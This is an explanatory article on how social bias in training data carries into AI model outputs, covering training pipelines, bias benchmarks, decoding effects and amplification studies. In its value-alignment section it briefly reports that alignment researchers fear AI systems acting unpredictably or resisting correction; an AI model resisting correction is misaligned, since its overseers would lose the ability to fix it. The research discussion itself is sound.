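# How bias in training data carries over into AI outputs, and how the public, practitioners and researchers perceive it

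## What training data, bias and value alignment mean

An AI model is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are the model's training data, which can include text, images, labels, and human judgements about which answers are good. A large collection of text or images is called a corpus. Most training data comes from people, directly or through other models that learned from people, and it reflects their prejudices, their blind spots and the inequalities of their societies. Models tend to reproduce these patterns. In this field, bias means a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays groups of people. For example, a model may write about doctors as if they were all men, or rate a job application lower when only the name on it changes.

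Research on the problem in language goes back to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a corpus. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a computer can use arithmetic to solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2016 that the same arithmetic paired man with doctor and woman with nurse. In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues published an association test. They measured how much closer European-American names were to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, did the same for African-American names, and took the difference as the bias. The European-American names were closer to the pleasant words, and male names were closer than female names to words about careers. These associations came from the text, not from programmers. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in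 *StereoSet*, credit the 2017 work as the first large study to find several kinds of stereotype in embeddings, beyond gender alone.

### How a language model is made

Today's language models learn in several stages, and people make choices at each one. Companies seldom publish their models' training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published the data for its Olmo 3 models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process.

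Pre-training comes first and uses more than 90% of the computing. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Olmo 3's corpus holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of them, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. So the judgement that counts for most at this stage is that of people who wrote web pages, most of whom had no idea that a model would be trained on their writing.

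Developers then filter the corpus. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and used simple rules to remove 85% of them: pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small program then scored each remaining page for quality. It was trained on examples the team chose, with chat transcripts and explanatory answers as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. The team repeated high-scoring pages and dropped low-scoring ones; in one illustration, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. The team also raised the share of science and software because small trial models trained on that mix did better on tests. Each of these rules changes whose writing the model learns from, even though none of them refers to a social group.

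The model then goes through a shorter phase of training on 100 billion more tokens, rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and another on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. The later stages are called post-training, and *OLMo-Detect*, a 2026 paper on identifying training data, briefly defines the three usual ones.

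In training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the model learns from prompts paired with good responses, predicting each response token by token as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the purpose as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers well. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, the team collected about 2.3 million examples, most of them mathematics and coding problems. Other companies' models wrote most of the responses, so any slant in those models could pass into Olmo along with their reasoning. The team evidently saw this danger, since it made a human judgement about values and filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

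Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a second model. Ettinger and colleagues used the newer method with 200,000 prompts, and no person ranked the answers. They marked a large model's answer as chosen and the answer from a much smaller model of the same family as rejected, assuming that the large model's answer is better.

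Training on checkable rewards suits tasks with a right answer. The model tries a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Open conversation has no such check, so the Olmo team had another language model grade each reply between 0 and 1. Human judgement affects this training through the choice of problems, the reference answers and the instructions to the grader. The grader's scores also reflect what it learned from its own training data.

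Developers do not all follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes open models, includes Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before preference training, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reward-based training. A bias in a finished model may come from pre-training, any later stage, or the instructions and setting in which it is used.

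The most capable commercial models are trained in broadly the same way, but less detail is public. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include web crawls, licensed collections, chats that users agreed to share, machine-generated text and acquired physical texts, but the summary does not give the proportion from each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 adds that paid workers choose between answers, test the model's safety and try to provoke failures. People make more of the preference judgements for these models than for Olmo 3 Think, though how many more is not public.

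### Four ways in which data can be biased

The word "biased" covers several different faults in data, and they call for different remedies.

Some groups are missing from training data or rarely appear in it. Olmo 3's language filter, for example, removes nearly all text in languages other than English, including much of what speakers of those languages say about themselves. A model with few examples of a group tends to make more mistakes about it or to describe it in outsiders' words. Collecting more data can help here.

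Other data contain plenty of information about a group but link it to a stereotype, as the text used to train the word embeddings linked women to nursing. Adding more data of the same kind would only strengthen the association.

Labels are a separate source of bias. Suppose a company trains a model to sort job applications, using its managers' past decisions as the labels for good and bad candidates. If the managers were prejudiced, the model learns to predict prejudiced decisions. A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Arrest records, for example, are a poor measure of crime if the police patrol some districts more than others. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the backgrounds of workers hired to label data can influence the data they produce. The paper is about data used to test for bias, but the warning applies equally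 to training data.

The last kind is the hardest to argue about because the data correctly reflect an inequality that exists in the world. For example, if most surgeons in a country are men, accurate hospital records will show mostly male surgeons.

### Bias and its baselines

Whether an output counts as biased can depend on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical case, women are 30% of the doctors mentioned in a corpus and 40% of the doctors working in the country. If a model trained on that corpus writes stories in which 35% of the doctors are women, it underrepresents women compared with the workforce but not compared with the corpus.

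The share of women in the stories, 35%, is five percentage points higher than in the corpus, five points lower than in the workforce and fifteen points short of equal numbers. One researcher could therefore truthfully report that the model reduces bias, and another that it under-represents women. If the figure had been 25%, the model would have enlarged the skew in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. Only the comparison with the corpus is evidence of how the model handled its data, and even then the shift from 30% to 35% might come from post-training or from the wording of the request.

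People also disagree over whether an accurate statistic can be a bias. Some argue that it cannot, because bias is a kind of error and a model that puts women at 40% of working doctors describes the workforce accurately. On this view, raising the figure to 50% would make the model wrong and hide the gap that someone studying discrimination in medicine wants to see.

The reply is that a true statement about a group does not justify treating each member as the average. A translation program that renders every doctor of unstated sex as "he" reflects a real majority but is still wrong about four doctors in ten. The statistic may also result from past exclusion, and a model that repeats it in careers advice or children's stories could help perpetuate the imbalance. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) argue similarly in *CrowS-Pairs* that stereotyping language about disadvantaged groups spreads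 false beliefs and entrenches inequality.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "bias" means. Both sides can accept that 40% is the right answer to a question about the workforce. They still disagree about uses where no fact settles the matter, such as how many doctors in a story should be women. That depends on values, so a study that reports "bias" without naming its baseline relies on an unstated value judgment.

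### Stereotype scores and their critics

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two test sets from 2020 that researchers still use, score a model's bias numerically. Both use equal treatment as the baseline. In Nadeem and colleagues' view, an ideal model would rate a housekeeper as equally likely to be Mexican or American, regardless of employment figures.

StereoSet contains 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers three ways to complete a context. Girls, in one of them, tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The first word is the stereotype, the second goes against it, and the third is nonsense, there to check whether the model can handle language at all. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, averaged over the groups and occupations tested.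 A score of 50 means no overall preference. The language score, lms, is the percentage of cases in which a meaningful option beats the nonsense. A combined score joins them:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. A fluent model with no preference would get 100, and a model that always favoured the stereotype would get 0.

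CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences on nine subjects, including race, age, religion and disability. The sentences in a pair should differ only in the group they name. One pair concerns an important discovery that "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist"; the other sentence has "male" instead. Simply comparing the probabilities of the words "female" and "male" would mix up stereotype with frequency, since a model may favour a word merely because it is common in the corpus. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the group words in place and score the words that the two sentences share. They hide each shared word in turn, and for a sentence S add up the results:

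score(S) = Σ log P(shared word | all the other words in S)

The stereotype score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely. Three widely used models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0. The paper suggests that RoBERTa did worse than BERT because its corpus included web pages that Reddit users had linked to. That may be so, but ALBERT was trained on the same encyclopedia and books as BERT and scored highest, so the corpus cannot fully explain the differences.

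Critics have also faulted the test items themselves. When Nangia and colleagues asked crowd workers to check samples from both sets, the workers confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples but only 62% of those from StereoSet. One published CrowS-Pairs example contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", although a person can be both. Another contains the phrase "people from the Canada", which a model could score lower because of its grammar. Blodgett and colleagues examined both sets and two others in 2021 and found poor definitions, logical failures and sentences unlike any that people normally write, according to *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026).

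This last fault can distort a result badly. Kohankhaki and colleagues filled sentence templates with different racial groups and had a range of models judge whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. The models wrongly judged harmless sentences to be negative unusually often when the sentences were about white people. The researchers suggest this is because American writers seldom state that someone is white. They write "president" and "Black president", so "white president" is an odd phrase, more common in some kinds of text than in others. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern across many models. If it is right, swapping one group word for another is a less even comparison than it looks.

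The scores are also narrow. Workers in the United States wrote the items for both sets, and the stereotypes are American. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses both sets, cautions that a model may pass them and still be biased in other ways. A score of 50 can even hide strong prejudice if a model favours stereotypes about some groups and reverses them for others. A preference between two ready-made sentences may also reveal little about how a model behaves in use. Delobelle and colleagues found in 2022 that, for BERT-type models, measures taken inside a model correlate poorly with bias in the tasks it performs. StereoSet is still a common starting point, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls it foundational, while noting that it cannot show where in a model a stereotype is located. Developers also have other tests, including one that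 Anthropic reports on, which uses questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that questions in this format often leave out the facts needed to answer them, so a stereotyped answer reveals an assumption.

### Value alignment and the people who judge it

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that they broadly agree on this idea, but their definitions vary widely and are often shallow. They define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to express abstract values in particular situations and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Value-alignment risk is the risk that a system will cause harm because its learned aims or values differ from those it should have.

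Bias inherited from training data is a failure of alignment when it conflicts with the values a model's developers intended, even if nobody suspects the model of having plans of its own. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including much that its developers would never want an assistant to produce. For example, a company may want its model to judge applicants on merit, but the model may have learned to rate them partly by name. Anthropic states that post-training aims to bring Claude's behaviour into line with a written constitution, which sets out the model's intended values. A prejudice from the training data that survived post-training and contradicted those values would be an alignment failure.

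Bias and misalignment are not always the same. A developer might be content with a prejudiced system, which would then match the developer's intentions but violate other people's values. Much of the alignment literature is also concerned with a different problem. McKinlay and colleagues found that its most prominent motives include the growing autonomy of AI systems and the fear that such systems will act unpredictably or resist correction. Their full analysis left out papers that dealt with a single value, which would exclude a study of fairness alone.

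The public means people in general, whether or not they use AI. Practitioners build, adapt or deploy AI systems at work. Technical researchers publish research on machine learning or alignment. These groups overlap, since an engineer at an AI company may also publish papers, and practitioners and researchers are also members of the public. Surveys also define the groups differently. Some count academics as practitioners, and a sample of "AI experts" may include people from both industry and universities. A gap between two groups can therefore be larger or smaller in one survey than in another simply because the surveys classified people differently.

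## Why a model that fits its data repeats the data's bias

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text accurately. If the text is skewed, an accurate prediction is skewed too, so a model can pick up a prejudice even when the program that trains it has no fault. Later steps, such as the method for choosing words from the model's predictions, can make the skew larger or smaller.

### The best prediction copies the skew

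Suppose that in a corpus the words "the nurse said that" come before "she" 80% of the time and before "he" 20% of the time. (Real text offers many other next words, but two keep the arithmetic simple.) The average penalty that pre-training reduces, −log of the probability given to the actual next word, is called the cross-entropy. In a context c it is:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c)

Here p(w | c) is the share of cases in which the word w follows c in the data, q(w | c) is the probability the model gives to w, and the sum runs over all possible next words. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "she" and "he" 50% each has an average penalty of 0.69, and one that gives "she" 95% has an average penalty of 0.64. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, only when the model gives "she" exactly 80%.

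The same holds for any context, because the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the data and the model. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so a perfect learner ends with q = p. If a model gave the two pronouns equal probability, training would push it back towards the 80% in the data. The formula does not distinguish a stereotype from a rule of grammar or a fact about the world, since all three help to predict the next word.

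The model copies how often a word appears in each context, which can differ from the word's overall share of the data. If "she" is common after "the nurse said that" and rarer after "the chief nurse said that", a perfect learner reproduces both frequencies. This difference matters when researchers compare a model with its data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a base model as an estimate of the distribution of its training text, and they note that an exact match would need an impractically large amount of data. Pre-training therefore moves a real model towards that distribution, including any bias in it, without reaching an exact match.

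### How the choice of words can enlarge the skew

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into text. The usual method draws each word at random according to its probability, after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

q_T(w) = q(w)^(1/T) / Σ q(v)^(1/T)

At temperature 1 the probabilities don't change, and the model follows "the nurse said that" with "she" 80% of the time. At 0.5 the formula squares each probability, giving 0.64 for "she" and 0.04 for "he", so the share of "she" rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. Some programs always choose the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. They would write "she" 100% of the time, even if its probability were only 51%. Temperatures above 1 shrink the majority, and at 2 "she" falls to 67%. The model and its training data are the same in every case. But if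 developers trained a second model on sentences drawn at 0.5, about 94% of that model's training sentences would use "she".

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) measured this effect in decision models, which are language models that choose among fixed options so that other software can act on the answer. In one test, the question was who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to the writer's gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" was its top answer in 89% of the cases where either one ranked first.

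The makers of these models advise users to act only on confident answers, but this helps less than one might expect. Havinga asked questions that lacked the facts needed to choose between two people and counted the answers that named one anyway. For IBM's granite-switch, a confidence threshold cut these answers from 347 to 212 and the stereotyped ones among them from roughly 264 to 180, but the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85%. The share also rose in two other models and fell slightly in a fourth.

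Decoding can reverse a skew. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. One model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that the manager in a story would be a woman, but with its default settings it wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories.

LLaDA's software draws a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities, so it often discards the unlikely words it draws. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, which would cut the other option's probability from 40% to 22%. That alone would have raised the share of female managers, since "she" was the likelier pronoun. The order of filling has a separate effect. When the software starts with the blanks that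 have the most probable candidates, then before it reaches the first pronoun it tends to write details that make a male character more likely. For occupations that the model rated as evenly balanced, stories begun in this order had male protagonists 69% of the time, against 49% for stories begun in random order.

Ordinary language models write from left to right, and sampling from them at temperature 1 follows their probabilities exactly. Lowering the temperature does not always have as large an effect as in the nurse example. When Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, wrote stories about 60 occupations, greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. An overall share can hide opposite shifts, towards women in some occupations and men in others. But Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) also found in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that decoding settings made little difference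 to a base model's gender skew, though they mattered more after post-training.

Results for finished models are mixed. In *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of gender and places, low temperature widened the gap when a model rated a man and a woman almost equally likely, as the formula predicts, but temperature had little effect on most models. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias for all the code-writing models it tested. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Nepali society, average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1, the opposite of the nurse example. A low temperature favours the most likely answer, so if post-training has made that answer neutral or disapproving, a higher temperature may make prejudiced answers more common.

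### Why rare groups get worse predictions

Training reduces the average error over all examples, and a small group contributes little to that average. For example, a model could learn either of two rules for a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. The first rule is wrong on 5% of A and 30% of B, or 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% overall. The second is wrong on 10% of each group, and therefore 10% overall. Training selects the first rule, although it is wrong six times as often for B as for A. The second rule would have the lower average only if B made up more than a fifth of the data.

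Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* how such a gap can grow. If a speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, some of them stop using it. The next version then has even less of their speech to learn from, and a system that began as fair can become unfair. They propose training for the worst case among populations that resemble the data, instead of for the average, which does not require recording who belongs to which group. In the example above, judging each rule by its worse-served group would select the even-handed rule, but errors on group A would double, from 5% to 10%. Whether to accept that increase is a question of values.

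The example assumes that one rule has to serve both groups. A large model can learn different rules for different groups, and then the main difficulty is a shortage of examples. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a medical review, distinguishes these two causes and lists a third, the influence of unrecorded factors. One of its examples is software that recognises dangerous moles about as well as certified dermatologists but does worse on darker skin, because its training images came mostly from fair-skinned patients. Balancing the labels does not solve this. *Deep social neuroscience* points out that a set of faces could be half happy and half sad but mostly of white people, and that a model trained on it would probably read Black people's expressions less well.

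Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a shortage of data leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true. They do not apply this to social groups. But if people write less about a group's members, more of the facts about them will appear only once, and a model will probably invent more of what it says about them.

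### Prejudiced labels and stand-in features

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which uses its managers' past decisions as labels, has equally qualified applicants from two groups of the same size, and the managers accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A model fits these decisions best by predicting a 60% chance of acceptance for applicants from A and 40% for those from B. It would also appear accurate when tested on further decisions by the same managers, because those decisions have the same bias as the training data. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, warns that models can learn to disfavour women in this way. In preference training, a model learns from people's choices between answers, so it also learns any prejudice in those choices.

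Even when nobody is prejudiced, labels can mislead if they measure the wrong thing, as when a health-care algorithm used the cost of treatment as its label for illness. An article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes research by Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues on scores that predict reoffending. Nyarko argues that such models usually do not measure what they are meant to, and that giving them more information can make matters worse. For instance, where police patrol some areas more than others, a person's address helps to predict arrest even if crime rates are the same everywhere. Adding the address then improves the model's predictions of arrest, which is its label, but makes it worse at predicting whether the person will reoffend.

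Deleting a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from the data often fails to remove the bias because other features can carry much of the same information. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* gives the example of postcode, income and ethnicity, which are closely related in the United States and some other countries.

In the hiring example, much of the gap can remain after the company deletes the group from its data but keeps the address. Suppose 90% of group A live in the north of a city, 90% of group B live in the south, and where people live has nothing to do with how well they work. Of the northern applicants, 90% belong to A and 10% to B, so the best prediction for the north is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%. For the south it is 42%. Group A then averages 56.4% and group B 43.6%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.8. Members of A who live in the south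 now also get the lower prediction of 42%. With more features, such as names, schools and hobbies, a model can identify the groups more reliably and bring the gap back towards 20 points.

### The claim that models amplify bias

A perfect learner that draws its answers at temperature 1 would neither add to a skew nor reduce it. The finding that started research on amplification came from a system that worked differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the people and objects involved. In the training images of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. In the model's labels for new images, the figure was 16%. They defined bias towards a group g in an activity o as

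b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) counts how often the two appear together and the sum runs over all groups. Amplification is the rise in b from the training images to the model's labels, for the group that was already over-represented.

The skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects in a second set of images. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but for those in which one sex made up more than 70% of the training data, the skew grew by an average of 7.2 points. Men's share of the people serving food or drink fell from 40% to 12%.

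Part of the amplification probably arises because the model gave each image only its highest-scoring description. If two cooks in three are women, "woman" is the better guess when a photograph does not clearly show the cook's gender, so a model that always makes the better guess labels nearly all the unclear images "woman". Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by requiring the labels as a whole to stay close to the training ratios. The amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy and without retraining the model.

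Image generators seemed to amplify bias too, until Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at what earlier comparisons had compared. They studied Stable Diffusion, which learned from images and captions collected from the web, and used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations. They subtracted the distance from an even split in the training images from the distance in the generated ones:

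A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, which looks like strong amplification of the bias.

The problem came from the captions, whose writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the captions for female mechanics, 68% stated the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. A prompt that doesn't mention gender therefore resembles the captions that don't mention it, and most of those belong to images of men. Among engineers whose captions did not state a gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison using training captions and prompts that were increasingly similar.

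| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Standard | 12.57 |
| Those that do not state a gender | Standard | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Standard | 6.76 |
| Those worded most like the prompts that do not state a gender | Standard | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

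The last figure slightly understates amplification, because many captions say "woman" or "man", and a model that follows them can hardly get the gender wrong. When the prompts were captions without such words, amplification was 2.05 points, still far below 12.57. Some of the 4.35 points also remains unexplained, especially for two of the four standard prompts. The researchers could not isolate the influence of the component that interprets prompts, because its training data are not public. They also used a version of that component to classify the faces.

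The result fits the cross-entropy argument well. The model had learned which images go with which words, and it was copying the pattern for captions that do not mention gender. Users who ask for an engineer still get a man nine times in ten. Balancing all the engineer images might therefore do little to change this if the captions without a stated gender stayed as they were.

### When theory predicts amplification

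Mathematicians can work out exactly when amplification occurs in models much simpler than a language model. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, did so for ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to the data and penalises large weights. They used "bias" for a gap in accuracy, whereas Zhao's group measured a skew in output. They compared the gap in error between two groups when one model learns from both with the gap when each group has a model of its own:

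amplification = gap with one shared model / gap with separate models

A value above 1 means sharing a model has widened the gap. This can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations, so balancing a dataset does not guarantee equal accuracy.

In the cases studied, models with more parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, and longer training widened it further until the effect levelled off. Smaller models generally narrowed it. Strong penalties on large weights, or stopping training early, kept the ratio near 1. The danger was greatest for large models when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

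Sharing a model can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues trained neural networks on images of digits coloured red or green at random, after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Models trained separately on each colour differed widely in accuracy, but a shared model did about equally well on both because what it learned from the cleaner red digits also applied to the green ones. The experiment suggests that the theory has some use beyond regression, though its formulas assume data close to a normal distribution and a network that can only compute weighted sums. The researchers caution that amplification may work differently in other networks.

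### The dispute over whether bias is "a data problem"

Hooker's *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021) disputes the view, held by many machine-learning researchers, that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She calls this the myth of the impartial model. She objects partly on practical grounds, because correcting a dataset by adding or reweighting examples requires developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and to have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?*, which takes up her argument, adds that developers rarely have either. Changing the model's design may take less work. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) also argues for looking beyond data, and identifies seven sources of harm, from data collection through development to use.

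Defenders of the data view can point to the cross-entropy argument and to Stable Diffusion, whose apparent amplification of bias mostly disappeared in a fair comparison. No decoding method would make a model portray nurses as female if the corpus gave no sign that they usually are. Critics can point to gaps that appear with balanced data, and to models that learn different things from the same text. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained simple models that predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words in Wikipedia. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no overall preference, one type of model scored 51% when it counted sequences of two words and 26% when it counted sequences of six. With a different method of handling sequences absent from the data, the scores stayed between 48% and 50%. The 26% score probably reflects crude handling of unfamiliar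 sentences more than social attitudes, but all the models were trained on the same text.

Often the question has no single answer. In the example of groups A and B, the harm to B comes from the combination of the 90:10 split and the decision to minimise the average error, and changing either would remove it. When a model faithfully copies a skew in its data, "a data problem" is a fair description, though it does not excuse the developers, who chose the data. The phrase is a poor description of errors that fall mainly on a small group, because the developers also chose what to minimise.

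### What theory cannot settle about large models

A model can have a low average penalty and still be badly wrong about people who seldom appear in its data. Suppose the nurse phrase accounts for one prediction in a million, and a model gives "she" a probability of 95% instead of 80%. Its penalty on that phrase rises by 0.14, but its average over the whole corpus rises by only 0.00000014, which is far too little for developers to notice.

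Most prompts never occur word for word in a corpus, so counting next words cannot give p(w | c) for them. The model's answer depends on how it generalises from similar text, and two models that predict the corpus equally well could generalise differently.

Bias can also grow as a text gets longer. In training, a model predicts the next token of real text, but in use it continues from its own words, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors accumulate as it does so. A small bias in the first sentence of a story can therefore become a large one by the time a pronoun appears. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical bound showing that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy provides little control over what a model writes. Experiments are needed to determine how close real models come to that worst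 case.

Post-training also changes the goal, because preference training and rewards push a model towards answers that score well, and the best-scoring model need not match the corpus at all. If raters or graders reward balanced answers, the 80% in the nurse example might fall to 50%, or fall further so that the model favours "he". The cross-entropy argument applies to the base model, so it cannot predict which of these will happen.

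## Studies that compare a model's training data with its output

If the cross-entropy argument is right, a base model will roughly reproduce the associations in its corpus. Researchers can test this when the corpus is public. For example, they can count how often each of many occupations appears alongside words for women in the training data, measure the same association in the model, and plot one dot for each occupation. If the dots lie close to a rising straight line, the associations in the data predict those in the model well.

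The usual summary is Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the dots lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when a straight line is no help in predicting the model. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in the model's figures that the best straight line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the model's figure for one occupation, ŷ is the line's prediction for it, and ȳ is the average of y over all occupations. Neither number shows whether the model's figures are higher or lower than those in the data. If a model gave women half their share in the corpus for every occupation, r would still be 1. Researchers have to subtract the data's figure from the model's to detect a shift like that.

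### Occupations in text

Thaler and colleagues studied both OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its training corpus Dolma, which holds about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 Dolma documents and counted gendered words such as "she", "he" and "uncle" in every sentence that named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and the female share was highest for homemaker, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the female share was also lower than women's share of workers in American employment statistics.

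The team then gave the base model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 continuations under each of four decoding settings. Including those from two post-trained versions of the model, the team collected over 3 million responses. They counted a response only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender.

The base model's figures correlated strongly with those for the corpus, but women were even rarer in its output than in the corpus. Their share was 8.5 percentage points lower on average, and 15.7 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry. It rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points.

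These figures come from a measure whose sign can confuse a reader:

A = (1/n) Σ (Gₒ − Tₒ)

Gₒ is women's share of the model's responses about occupation o, Tₒ is their share in the corpus, and n is the number of occupations. A positive result means that women's share is higher on average in the output than in the corpus, and a negative result means that it is lower, although the paper introduces positive values as amplification of bias and negative ones as the opposite. The result is −10 both when women fall from 20% of welders in the corpus to 10% in the output, which increases the imbalance, and when they fall from 85% of homemakers to 75%, which reduces it. Men dominate most occupations in Dolma, so a negative average here usually means a larger imbalance, and Thaler and colleagues do describe the base model as amplifying bias.

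On the same measure, the version trained on example answers scored +10.5, and the version that also had preference training scored +27.1. The average distance from an even split is a clearer measure. It was 25 points in the corpus, 35 in the base model, 21 after training on example answers and 25 after preference training. The last model was therefore as far from an even split as the corpus, but its imbalance was mostly towards women. Some of the old pattern remained, since women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction.

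Gender counts in the post-training data do not explain this reversal. Men's words made up 61% of the gendered words in the example answers, and both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data leaned male. The rejected answers leaned further, and the researchers suggest that training against them pushed the model away from stereotypes, though they did not test this. Part of the difference may also come from the prompts, because the base model continued sentences while the other two models answered requests to describe a person.

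The base model's 8.5-point shift is also somewhat uncertain. The team counted a corpus sentence containing both "he" and "she" toward both totals but discarded responses that mixed the two. This could make the output look more lopsided than the corpus, as mismatched captions and prompts did for Stable Diffusion. The strong correlation is more reliable than the size of the shift.

### People in captioned images

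Images pose a further problem because captions often leave out the gender or ethnicity of the people shown. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added these labels to a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Their software detected people and discarded figures too small to judge, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images. Three existing AI models labelled samples for perceived gender and for perceived race or ethnicity. The team trained its own classifiers mainly on examples where all three models agreed, then used those classifiers to label everyone else.

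The gender classifier agreed with the three models on 97.2% of examples held back from training, and it scored 95% and 90% on two other labelled datasets. Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Their labels differed from the classifier's only over unclear cases and mixed groups, never between man and woman. Race and ethnicity were harder to label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.638 between the people and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier was thus about as reliable as a second person, on categories where people often disagree. It also gave the label "unclear" to more than half of the people pictured.

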